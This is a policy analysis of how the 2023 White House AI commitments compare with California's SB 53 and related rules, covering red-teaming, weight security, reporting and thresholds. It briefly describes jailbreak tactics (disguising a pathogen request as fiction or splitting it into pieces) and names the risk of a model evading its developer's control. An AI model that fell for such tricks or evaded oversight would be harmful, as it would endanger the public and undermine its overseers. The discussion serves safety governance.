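# The 2023 White House AI commitments in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

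## What the companies promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test, secure and report on their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws impose binding duties on four matters covered by the commitments: testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting models from theft, sharing information about risks, and publishing reports on new models. Whether the laws require more than the companies promised depends on small differences in wording, so the text of the commitments, about three pages long, needs a close reading.

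Four of the signatories were large technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and three were AI laboratories (Anthropic, Inflection and OpenAI). On 12 September 2023 the White House announced that eight more companies had signed a slightly altered text: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), but the announcement does not specify which of the two texts Apple signed.

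The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, contains these commitments:

1. Red-team models, that is, try deliberately to make them fail or do harm, using both staff and outsiders.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks among companies and with governments.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
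5. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

### What a voluntary commitment binds a company to

The White House attached no penalty to breaking these promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it also set up no mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept them.

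A public promise can still gain legal force through consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary*, a law firm's commentary, applies that power to the pledges. Senior executives affirmed a published list at the White House, and several companies then repeated the promises to the public; OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, for instance, reprints all eight. The FTC has brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, which governed transfers of Europeans' personal data to the United States. In such cases the agency considers the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, so loose wording is not a complete defence. The states have almost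 identical powers.

The argument works better for some pledges than for others. Kelley Drye identified testing and public reporting as promises the FTC could act on immediately, but conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies leeway. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, has also noted that liability ordinarily requires a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Someone choosing a chatbot probably does not consider which employees can copy the model, so the pledge on model weights looks hardest to enforce this way. The FTC still claims authority to police AI companies for deception. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a policy statement the agency proposed in July 2026, but the statement concerns companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed purposes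 and has little to do with safety testing.

The voluntary approach also had defenders. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) argued that a law compelling AI companies to hand over data might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She cited a court decision that struck down a Maryland law forcing online platforms to publish data on political advertisements. Voluntary disclosure avoids this problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that the companies had signed voluntarily. They thought it fair to assume that the administration had offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that might refuse.

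### The wording of four commitments

**Red-teaming** is a term from security work, where testers play the attacker to find weaknesses before real attackers do. A tester might ask a chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen and, if it refuses, try again with the request disguised as fiction or split into harmless-looking pieces. If the chatbot answers, a biologist can judge whether the answer would have helped anyone. Testers may be company staff (internal red-teaming) or outsiders (external red-teaming).

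The companies promised both. They committed to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime for all major public releases of new models within scope, and to drawing on independent experts for it. They also promised "significant attention" to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as help with designing or acquiring a weapon (nuclear weapons are not on the list);
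- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- the effects of letting a model use tools and interact with other systems, including control of physical equipment;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination.

The testing commitment leaves out a good deal. The White House told the public in September that testing would take place before release, but the commitment itself contains no such phrase, though the separate pledge on public reports does refer to testing a model's fitness for deployment. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, noted that there was no common set of tests. Most importantly, the commitment does not tie the decision to release a model to the test results. Read literally, it allows a company to release a model even after red-teaming finds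 something alarming. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, observed that companies do not have to brief senior staff on the results before they decide, or let outsiders test the final version of a model, even though earlier versions may have behaved differently.

On **information sharing**, the companies committed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing and adopting shared safety standards. The text cites as an example the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The forum "can facilitate" sharing news of advances in capability, emerging threats and attempts to circumvent safeguards, meaning tricks users try to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The companies would also engage closely with governments,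 civil society and academia "as appropriate".

So the firm promise is membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI partly met it five days later, when they launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. No company promised to report any particular event to anyone, and the text sets no deadline and does not define an incident. A member that attended every meeting but disclosed nothing would therefore be hard to accuse of a breach.

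A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to improve the model's output. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on their own machines without paying for the training, and can often train away its safeguards. The signatories therefore agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". They undertook to limit access to people whose job requires it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats (employees or contractors who might steal or leak the file), and to store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

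These are the most concrete practices in the document, but the standard for the insider-threat programme is relative. The programme has to be consistent with the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company that protects those secrets poorly can meet the standard with a poor programme. The pledge also covers only unreleased weights. Meta was already letting anyone download some of its most advanced models, and as Ee and O'Brien noted, the companies reached no agreement on how to decide when publishing weights is acceptable.

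**Public reports.** The companies committed to publish a report for every new significant public release within scope. The report "should include" the company's safety evaluations, any performance limitations that bear on appropriate use, a discussion of the model's effects on fairness, bias and other risks to society, and the results of adversarial testing (red-teaming). Companies must publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they judge disclosure responsible. The red-teaming pledge adds the company's red-teaming and safety procedures to the report's contents. WilmerHale found no requirement on how often the reports must appear or how detailed they must be. The commitments also set no deadline for publishing a report after a model's release, so a report three months after launch would satisfy the wording.

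### How strong the verbs are

The 2023 commitments never use "shall", the word American legislatures use to create duties. Their verbs vary widely in strength, sometimes within a single pledge. The table lists them from firmest to weakest.

| Wording | Where it occurs | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to publish" | Public reports | A significant release in scope with no report |
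| "commit to establish or join" | Information sharing, body text | Belonging to no forum |
| "will treat", with "limiting access" and "storing" spelled out | Model weights, body text | Open access to the weights within the company, or no insider-threat programme |
| "commit to … developing" | Red-teaming, body text | Having no regime at all; a weak one is hard to fault |
| "should include" | Contents of public reports | Uncertain: "should" may be a duty or advice |
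| "invest in" | Model weights, heading | Spending nothing |
| "work toward" | Information sharing, heading | Making no effort |
| "can facilitate" | Exchange of news about risks within the forum | Nothing |

The headings of two pledges are misleading on their own. The pledge on model weights lists specific practices, though the words "invest in" in its heading make it sound weak. On information sharing, the text commits companies more firmly than the heading does to joining a forum, but less firmly to sharing anything in it.

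Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and had two people score 16 companies on each. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent. The commitments' ambiguous wording was a core source of their initial disagreement, though gaps in what the companies had published also contributed.

### Which models the promises cover

Under a scope clause, the July commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier are OpenAI's GPT-4 and its image model DALL-E 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. Those commitments therefore covered none of these models. For example, the pledge to guard unreleased weights did not apply to the weights of GPT-4, which OpenAI had never released.

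The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the commitments cover every later model better than GPT-4, which by now includes a great many. If it means the time of each release, they cover only a model that beats everything on the market, and a company that launches the world's second-best model has not promised to red-team it or publish a report on it. The drafters also did not say how to measure "overall more powerful", and a model may write better code than its rivals but reason worse about chemistry.

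Both state laws use a different measure, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers commonly estimate it for a language model at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion weights that learns from 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in both laws. A developer can calculate this figure in advance and without looking at competitors, but it is only a rough guide to a model's ability. A fixed threshold also covers more models as budgets grow, and the computing power behind AI has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

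The September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the "current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This promise is broader than the July one for a company well behind the leaders, because it covers the company's next flagship even if rivals passed that level long before. The two clauses cover nearly the same models for the leading company.

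Other changes in September loosened the text. The five red-teaming areas now apply only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which is somewhat circular, since red-teaming is one way developers find out what a model can do. The forum's exchange of information must be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, so a company could cite a confidentiality clause as a reason not to share. The same qualifier appears under red-teaming, in a sentence about what companies "understand", where it is hard to see what it limits. The introduction now recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, which is sensible because some of the new signatories mostly did not build their own models. The wording on model weights and public reports stayed the same.

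### How long the promises last

Both texts state in the same words that the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". An intention is weaker than a commitment. Neither text specifies what counts as "regulations", which could mean federal law only or state law as well. The scope is also unclear. A law on red-teaming and reports might end just those two pledges, all eight, or none because it does not cover watermarks or bias.

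In 2023 the people involved looked to the federal government for binding rules. The July document calls the pledges "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". President Biden promised to work with both parties on legislation, according to the White House transcript of the announcement. His chief of staff, Jeff Zients, spoke of pressing Congress for authority to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring", as WilmerHale reported. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, likewise wrote that moving beyond non-binding statements would take congressional action (CNAS, 2023). Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. As Wang and colleagues noted, the rescission did not affect the companies' pledges, which were still in place when California legislated later that year.

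## How the pledges were kept and how published frameworks emerged, 2023 to mid-2025

Two years passed between the first signatures and a systematic check on whether the companies had done what they promised, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2025. Each of their 30 indicators quotes words from the commitments. A company earned the point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it was doing what the indicator described. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. The researchers searched blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies by hand, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed.

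The average score was 53 percent, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent (25 points), and Apple lowest, at 13 percent (4 points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks, so most of the promises could be kept in public view.

The companies were especially weak on securing model weights. The rubric has three indicators for this: cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on who can access the weights. The 16 companies averaged 17 percent, and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The average implies that the companies earned eight of 48 possible points, all of which went to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

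The 17 percent is best read as a measure of how little outsiders can verify, and the other 11 companies may still guard their models. Public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments under which the companies promised to publish evidence of what they do. A company that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it scores the same as a company with no security, and companies have decent reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that companies could publish something more without harming their security or their business. Signatories that mostly do not build their own models also have few weights to guard.

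The same limit affects the other three pledges to different degrees:

- Public reporting has seven indicators, among them capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Here publishing is the promised act, so the score comes close to measuring compliance.
- Red-teaming has three: internal testing, external testing, and coverage of the listed risks. A company gets credit for documents showing that it tested, however good or bad the tests were.
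- Information sharing has four, and two of them concern a forum or similar mechanism. Some companies may lack the authority to disclose what they have told governments or each other, so real sharing can go unrewarded.

The study also could not establish whether the pledges changed what companies did. A company that had always red-teamed its models scored as well as one that began because of its pledge. Wang and colleagues suggested that future signatories publish a report, six months after signing, on what they had done to meet each commitment, which would help to distinguish new practices from existing ones. They also wanted commitments to state more precisely what counts as fulfilment and to suit the kind of company that signs them.

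### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies responded to the information-sharing pledge through the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in 2024. The Forum supports safety research and publishes guidance on how to test advanced models. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models.

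That agreement went further than the pledge, but it came 20 months later, and the exchange is private. The public cannot see whether a Forum member has reported anything, such as a model's role in a serious cyberattack, and the state has no right to the information.

Wang and colleagues found that the six forum members had the six highest overall scores on the pledges, each at least 60 percent. Points for membership can account for little of their lead, since the two indicators about a forum are together worth less than 7 percentage points. The six are also large or well-funded developers that all signed in July 2023, and the study found that earlier signatories scored higher. There are too few companies to separate the effects of membership, resources and signing date.

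### The federal reporting duties of October 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 turned parts of three pledges into legal duties. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Developers of models above a computing threshold had to tell the federal government about their training plans, the measures protecting their model weights, and the results of their red-team tests. The White House presented the order as building on the voluntary commitments.

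These duties required developers to inform the government but not to publish anything, and no test result barred a company from releasing a model. The duties were imposed by executive order, so they lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order's computing threshold survived in California's bills of 2024 and 2025. It applied to models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and both bills use that phrase word for word. The state laws therefore follow the executive order on which models to cover, rather than the pledges, which set no computing threshold.

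### From promising tests to publishing thresholds

The red-teaming pledge left open what a company should do if a test went badly. Some developers began to write their own rules for this. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both documents work in roughly the same way. The company identifies dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, tests each new model against those thresholds, and states in advance which safeguards it will add if a model crosses one.

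In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including all seven original White House signatories, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do when a model reached them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring its risk below the threshold.

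The Seoul commitments were considerably stricter than the 2023 pledges, because releasing a model after an alarming test result would now break a promise if the result crossed a threshold the company had set. The strength of that promise depends heavily on the thresholds, which each company chooses and can revise. The commitments were also voluntary and carried no penalty. The frameworks had to cover only severe risks, so a company could publish a complete one that left out bias and discrimination, which were among the five areas in the red-teaming pledge.

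One paragraph of the Seoul document restates all eight White House pledges, several of them in almost the words of the 2023 headings, including the pledges to conduct internal and external red-teaming, "work toward" information sharing, and "invest in" safeguards for unreleased model weights. The Seoul document added a published framework with thresholds, the part that SB 53 later made compulsory.

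By early 2025 the frameworks were affecting releases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collected several examples. In February Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the company's third level of safeguards, then required for any model able to give people with a basic technical background significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released Claude Opus 4 in May with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a later revision might reach the critical level. Outsiders could learn from these statements how close each model had come to a threshold set in advance. The 2023 pledge on public reports had not required companies to disclose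 this.

These cases show companies following their own rules when the burden was moderate, but not what a company would do if its framework required it to shelve a finished product while a rival was about to launch.

### SB 1047, the stricter bill that failed

California's first attempt to legislate, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have regulated what developers do as well as what they publish. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that exceeded the 10^26 threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June 2024 version. The committee described the bill as aimed at models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

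Before training a model, a developer would have needed safeguards against unauthorised access to it, the ability to shut it down completely, and a written safety and security protocol. The June text required the protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed on its own; and other harms of similar severity. After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and put safeguards in place before releasing it.

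The amended text prohibited a developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An earlier version told developers to "refrain from" releasing such a model. Committee staff looked up the verb in a dictionary and concluded that it arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release the model.

The June version of the bill would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The version that passed would have required them to retain an independent auditor to assess their compliance. A violation that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that put public safety in imminent danger, could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

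Industry groups raised two practical objections with some merit. The bill's first version let developers exempt a model they believed to be harmless, but they had to decide before training it. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist. The committee removed the exemption, so every covered model would go through the same assessment.

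The Chamber's other complaint concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. No developer can shut down copies running on other people's computers, so a duty to do so would have effectively banned publishing weights. The amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. They did not settle whether a developer should be responsible for harm someone else causes with a downloaded copy.

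Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes at length, gives three main reasons:

- The bill looked only at the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove equally dangerous, and the public could get "a false sense of security".
- It ignored how people use a model. The same strict standards applied to a system in a high-risk setting and to one performing basic functions.
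- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

The first of these reasons implies a law that covers more models, and the second implies a law that regulates uses. Commissioning research, as Newsom did, could address only the third. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, or that California had no role in solving it.

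A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power, even though the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups had quoted his own words about smaller models against it. His signature suggests that SB 1047's size threshold had been less of an obstacle than its bar on release, its audits and its heavy penalties, though the veto message does not object to any of those three by name.

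### The California Report

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on frontier models. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and incorporated public comments into the final version of 17 June, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The report does not endorse or oppose any bill.

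Bommasani and colleagues adopted the slogan "trust but verify" and used industrial history to argue for verification. Tobacco companies publicly stressed doubt about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and oil companies did much the same with accurate forecasts of global warming. Bommasani and colleagues concluded, without accusing AI companies of similar motives, that the firms closest to a technology know the most about its risks and that outsiders need a way to see and check what those firms know. On a 2024 index of how open 14 major developers are, the average score was 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing what the developer does about them.

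The report's recommendations cover most of the ground that SB 1047 covered, but replace commands about conduct with disclosure and outside scrutiny.

| Matter | SB 1047, June 2024 version | California Report, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Specify in advance tests that would give reasonable assurance against critical harm | Publish how the developer and outsiders tested the model, including how much access outsiders had and who paid them |
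| Release | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk remains | No prohibition proposed |
| Outside checks | Certificate from an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Independent assessment of risks, with legal protection for researchers |
| Model weights | Protect the model before training starts | Disclose security practices |
| Incidents | Report to the state within 72 hours | A government system with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users |

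On third-party assessment, the report's main concern was that companies could punish the people who test their products. Many terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who exposes a flaw risks losing access or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues favoured a legal safe harbour like the one that protects people who look for flaws in ordinary software. Independent researchers may find dangers that a company's own rules don't cover, whereas SB 1047's audits checked whether the company followed those rules. The report treated outside evaluation as essential but also recorded comments that the field was immature and had no agreed standards.

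Incident reporting came from aviation and medicine, where regulators collect accounts of accidents and near misses to spot patterns. According to the report, a law would have to specify which events count, what information an incident report contains, who must file one, and who receives it. The 2023 pledge on information sharing had not specified any of these.

The report also addressed the First Amendment concern that Nonnecke, one of the experts who reviewed its draft, had raised in 2023. According to the report, courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not undue. That standard leaves some legal risk for any duty to publish an opinion, such as a company's view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

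### Where the pledges appear in California's documents

These documents rarely mention the 2023 pledges explicitly. Bommasani and colleagues mention them once from the introduction through the discussion of transparency. In a survey of existing policies, they note that voluntary commitments secured by the Biden administration and by the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, indicate that companies should publish transparency reports. They then find that those policies leave out crucial elements, and they treat the pledge as a precedent that fell short.

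The report's passage on model weights calls for openness about how developers protect "unreleased model weights" from theft by insiders and outsiders, and lists insider-threat detection and access controls among the practices that are hard to verify. Both the phrase and the practices appear in the 2023 White House text. As evidence that the matter is a global priority, however, the report cites the G7's code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, but not the White House commitments. The Seoul commitments had restated the White House pledge almost verbatim, so the wording probably reached California through them.

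Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, was familiar with the 2023 pledges, since he also co-wrote the study that scored the companies on them.

The legislature's papers contain even less about the 2023 commitments. The 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses existing guidance on AI risk, namely the federal risk management framework, the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and two open letters from researchers and executives. It does not discuss the commitments, and comes closest when it remarks that the bill's risk assessments align with "procedures these developers already claim to implement".

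By July 2025, SB 53's supporters were relying more openly on voluntary promises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as an attempt to carry out the California Report's recommendations, and cited the report for nearly every part of it. The sponsors added that publishing and following a safety protocol was in line with commitments companies had already made. They traced other elements to the same index of developers' openness that the report had used. Neither the committee's comments nor the sponsors' letter mentioned the White House pledges or the Seoul commitments.

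The draft bill included a finding that developers had "already voluntarily committed to creating safety and security protocols" and to releasing the results of risk assessments. The promise to release results could refer to either the 2023 White House commitments or the Seoul commitments. The promise to create protocols fits Seoul much better, because the 2023 text included a red-teaming regime but no written protocol for managing severe risks.

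## Who and which risks SB 53 covers, and how it is enforced

The bill's finding about promises developers had already made changed before it became law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text in a database of AI laws. In that text, the legislature found that the major developers had "voluntarily established" published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was still not consistent or sufficient, so the state needed mandatory reports. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

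SB 53 applies to every developer that meets its definitions, whereas the pledges bound only companies that chose to sign. Its definitions also cover different models, companies and risks than the pledges did.

### Models

SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. An image generator such as DALL-E 2, which the July 2023 text named as part of the industry frontier, might not meet this definition, and a huge model that only designs proteins might not either.

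The threshold counts operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). The pledges instead used relative tests, comparing a model with the "current industry frontier" in the July text and with the company's own best model in the September text. The table applies these tests to three hypothetical models, taking "current" to mean the time of each release.

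| Hypothetical model | July 2023 pledges | September 2023 pledges | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record-setter:** 9 × 10^25 operations, better than every released model | Yes | Yes, unless the company has a better unreleased model | No |
| **Follower:** 3 × 10^26 operations, behind its rivals | No | Yes, if it is the company's best so far | Yes |
| **Extended model:** 7 × 10^25 operations in the original run, 4 × 10^25 in later training | Only if it beats every released model | Only if it is the company's best so far | Yes, at 1.1 × 10^26 |

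*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, raises the worrying possibility that a developer with a more efficient training method could release the world's most capable model without having any obligations for it under SB 53. It also gives an existing example of risk below the threshold. DeepSeek's latest models at the time fell outside the law's definition, although federal testing indicated that they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that defeat a model's safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

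If "current" means July 2023 instead, the July pledges probably cover the follower too.

SB 53 counts later training toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot avoid the law by stopping the original run just short of that number and calling the rest fine-tuning. The developer has to keep a running total of the compute used to train a model, and a commentary in the National Law Review advises companies to check continually whether they meet the law's definitions.

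The rule is less clear when two companies share the work. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company trains it further with another 4 × 10^25. The result may well be a frontier model, but the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that a person "has used, or intends to use", and neither company has used enough. Read literally, the law could leave this model without a responsible developer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups had complained that the bill did not adequately address companies that modify other firms' models. They wanted a clause freeing the original developer from responsibility for such changes, but the enacted law does not include one.

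SB 53 also differs from the July pledges in timing. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with that much computing power, so it can have duties before it has anything to release. A large developer's framework must also cover its existing frontier models, whereas the July pledges exempted existing models such as GPT-4.

Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded SB 53's threshold when the law passed, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A commentary on JD Supra, a site for law firms' publications, cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the threshold far above any current model, which is hard to reconcile with the estimates that a few had already exceeded it.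 Outsiders mostly have to guess which models are above the threshold because few companies have disclosed crossing it.

Unlike the pledges' relative test, SB 53's numerical threshold doesn't move automatically with the technology. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering factors such as whether outsiders can verify that a model or company is covered. Only the legislature can adopt these recommendations. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation, which would have been much quicker.

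### Developers

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers also may not retaliate against certain employees who raise concerns.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, summarize its risk assessments in its reports on new models, and send California summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models.

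Amendments late in the session raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise billions of dollars, train a model with 10^27 operations, and stay in the lighter tier because it had few customers. If its revenue passed $500 million in March 2027, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. The California Report had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size largely for this reason, and the trade groups quoted the warning in their objections. The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies the cost of producing reports and frameworks.

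Brookings noted a worry that companies might avoid the law by training models with just under 10^26 operations or by arranging their business to stay below the revenue threshold. Counting affiliates' revenue makes the second tactic harder, because moving a laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales would not help.

Which of the 16 signatories meet both tests is largely a matter of inference, because companies publish so little about computing power:

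- **Probably large frontier developers:** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Brookings names these five among the five to eight companies it believes the law covers. OpenAI evidently agrees in its own case. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and European rules.
- **Probably outside:** Adobe, IBM, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI, which have not made their names by training the largest general-purpose models, and Cohere, Inflection and Stability AI, whose budgets are much smaller than the leaders'.
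- **Unclear:** Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. All three far exceed the revenue line, but it is uncertain whether they have trained a model above the computing threshold.

SB 53 probably covers at least one company that never signed the White House commitments. xAI appears to have crossed the computing threshold, and it belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X, whose revenue counts toward the $500 million threshold. The law's definitions don't depend on nationality, so a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek could become a frontier developer by training a larger model.

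Anthropic made this wider reach part of its case for the bill. It argued in its letter of support, which the Assembly committee quotes, that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete.

### Catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term limits what companies must assess and publish. The definition has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them.

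Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. This covers more of a model's life than the red-teaming pledge, which applied to major public releases. A model that only the company's own staff use can pose a catastrophic risk, and so can stored model weights.

SB 53 covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The July 2025 version of the bill required more than 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The 2023 White House commitments set no minimum level of harm.

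SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a chatbot contributes to one death in each of 60 unrelated conversations, the total exceeds 50 but no single incident does, so the harm probably falls outside the definition. The law does not define "incident", so a fraud that takes $1,000 from each of two million people might count as one incident or as two million.

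SB 53 covers a risk only if it involves the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

For a risk to be catastrophic, the enacted text of SB 53 requires both deaths or damage on the specified scale and one of the three kinds of conduct. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as alternatives. Under the enacted text, a model that evades its user's control poses a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm on that scale.

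The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, as that source. The other exclusions are lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

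Compared with the five areas that the companies promised to examine in red-teaming, the result is mostly narrower:

| Area in the 2023 pledges | Closest part of SB 53's definition | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Expert-level help with a weapon | Adds nuclear weapons, but leaves out weaker help that still makes a weapon easier to obtain |
| Cyber capabilities | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Leaves out attacks that people direct with a model's help |
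| Tool use and control of physical systems | None of its own | Matters only if it leads to one of the three kinds of conduct |
| Self-replication | Evading the control of the developer or user | Replaces a capability with a kind of behaviour |
| Bias, discrimination and other risks to society | None | Disappears |

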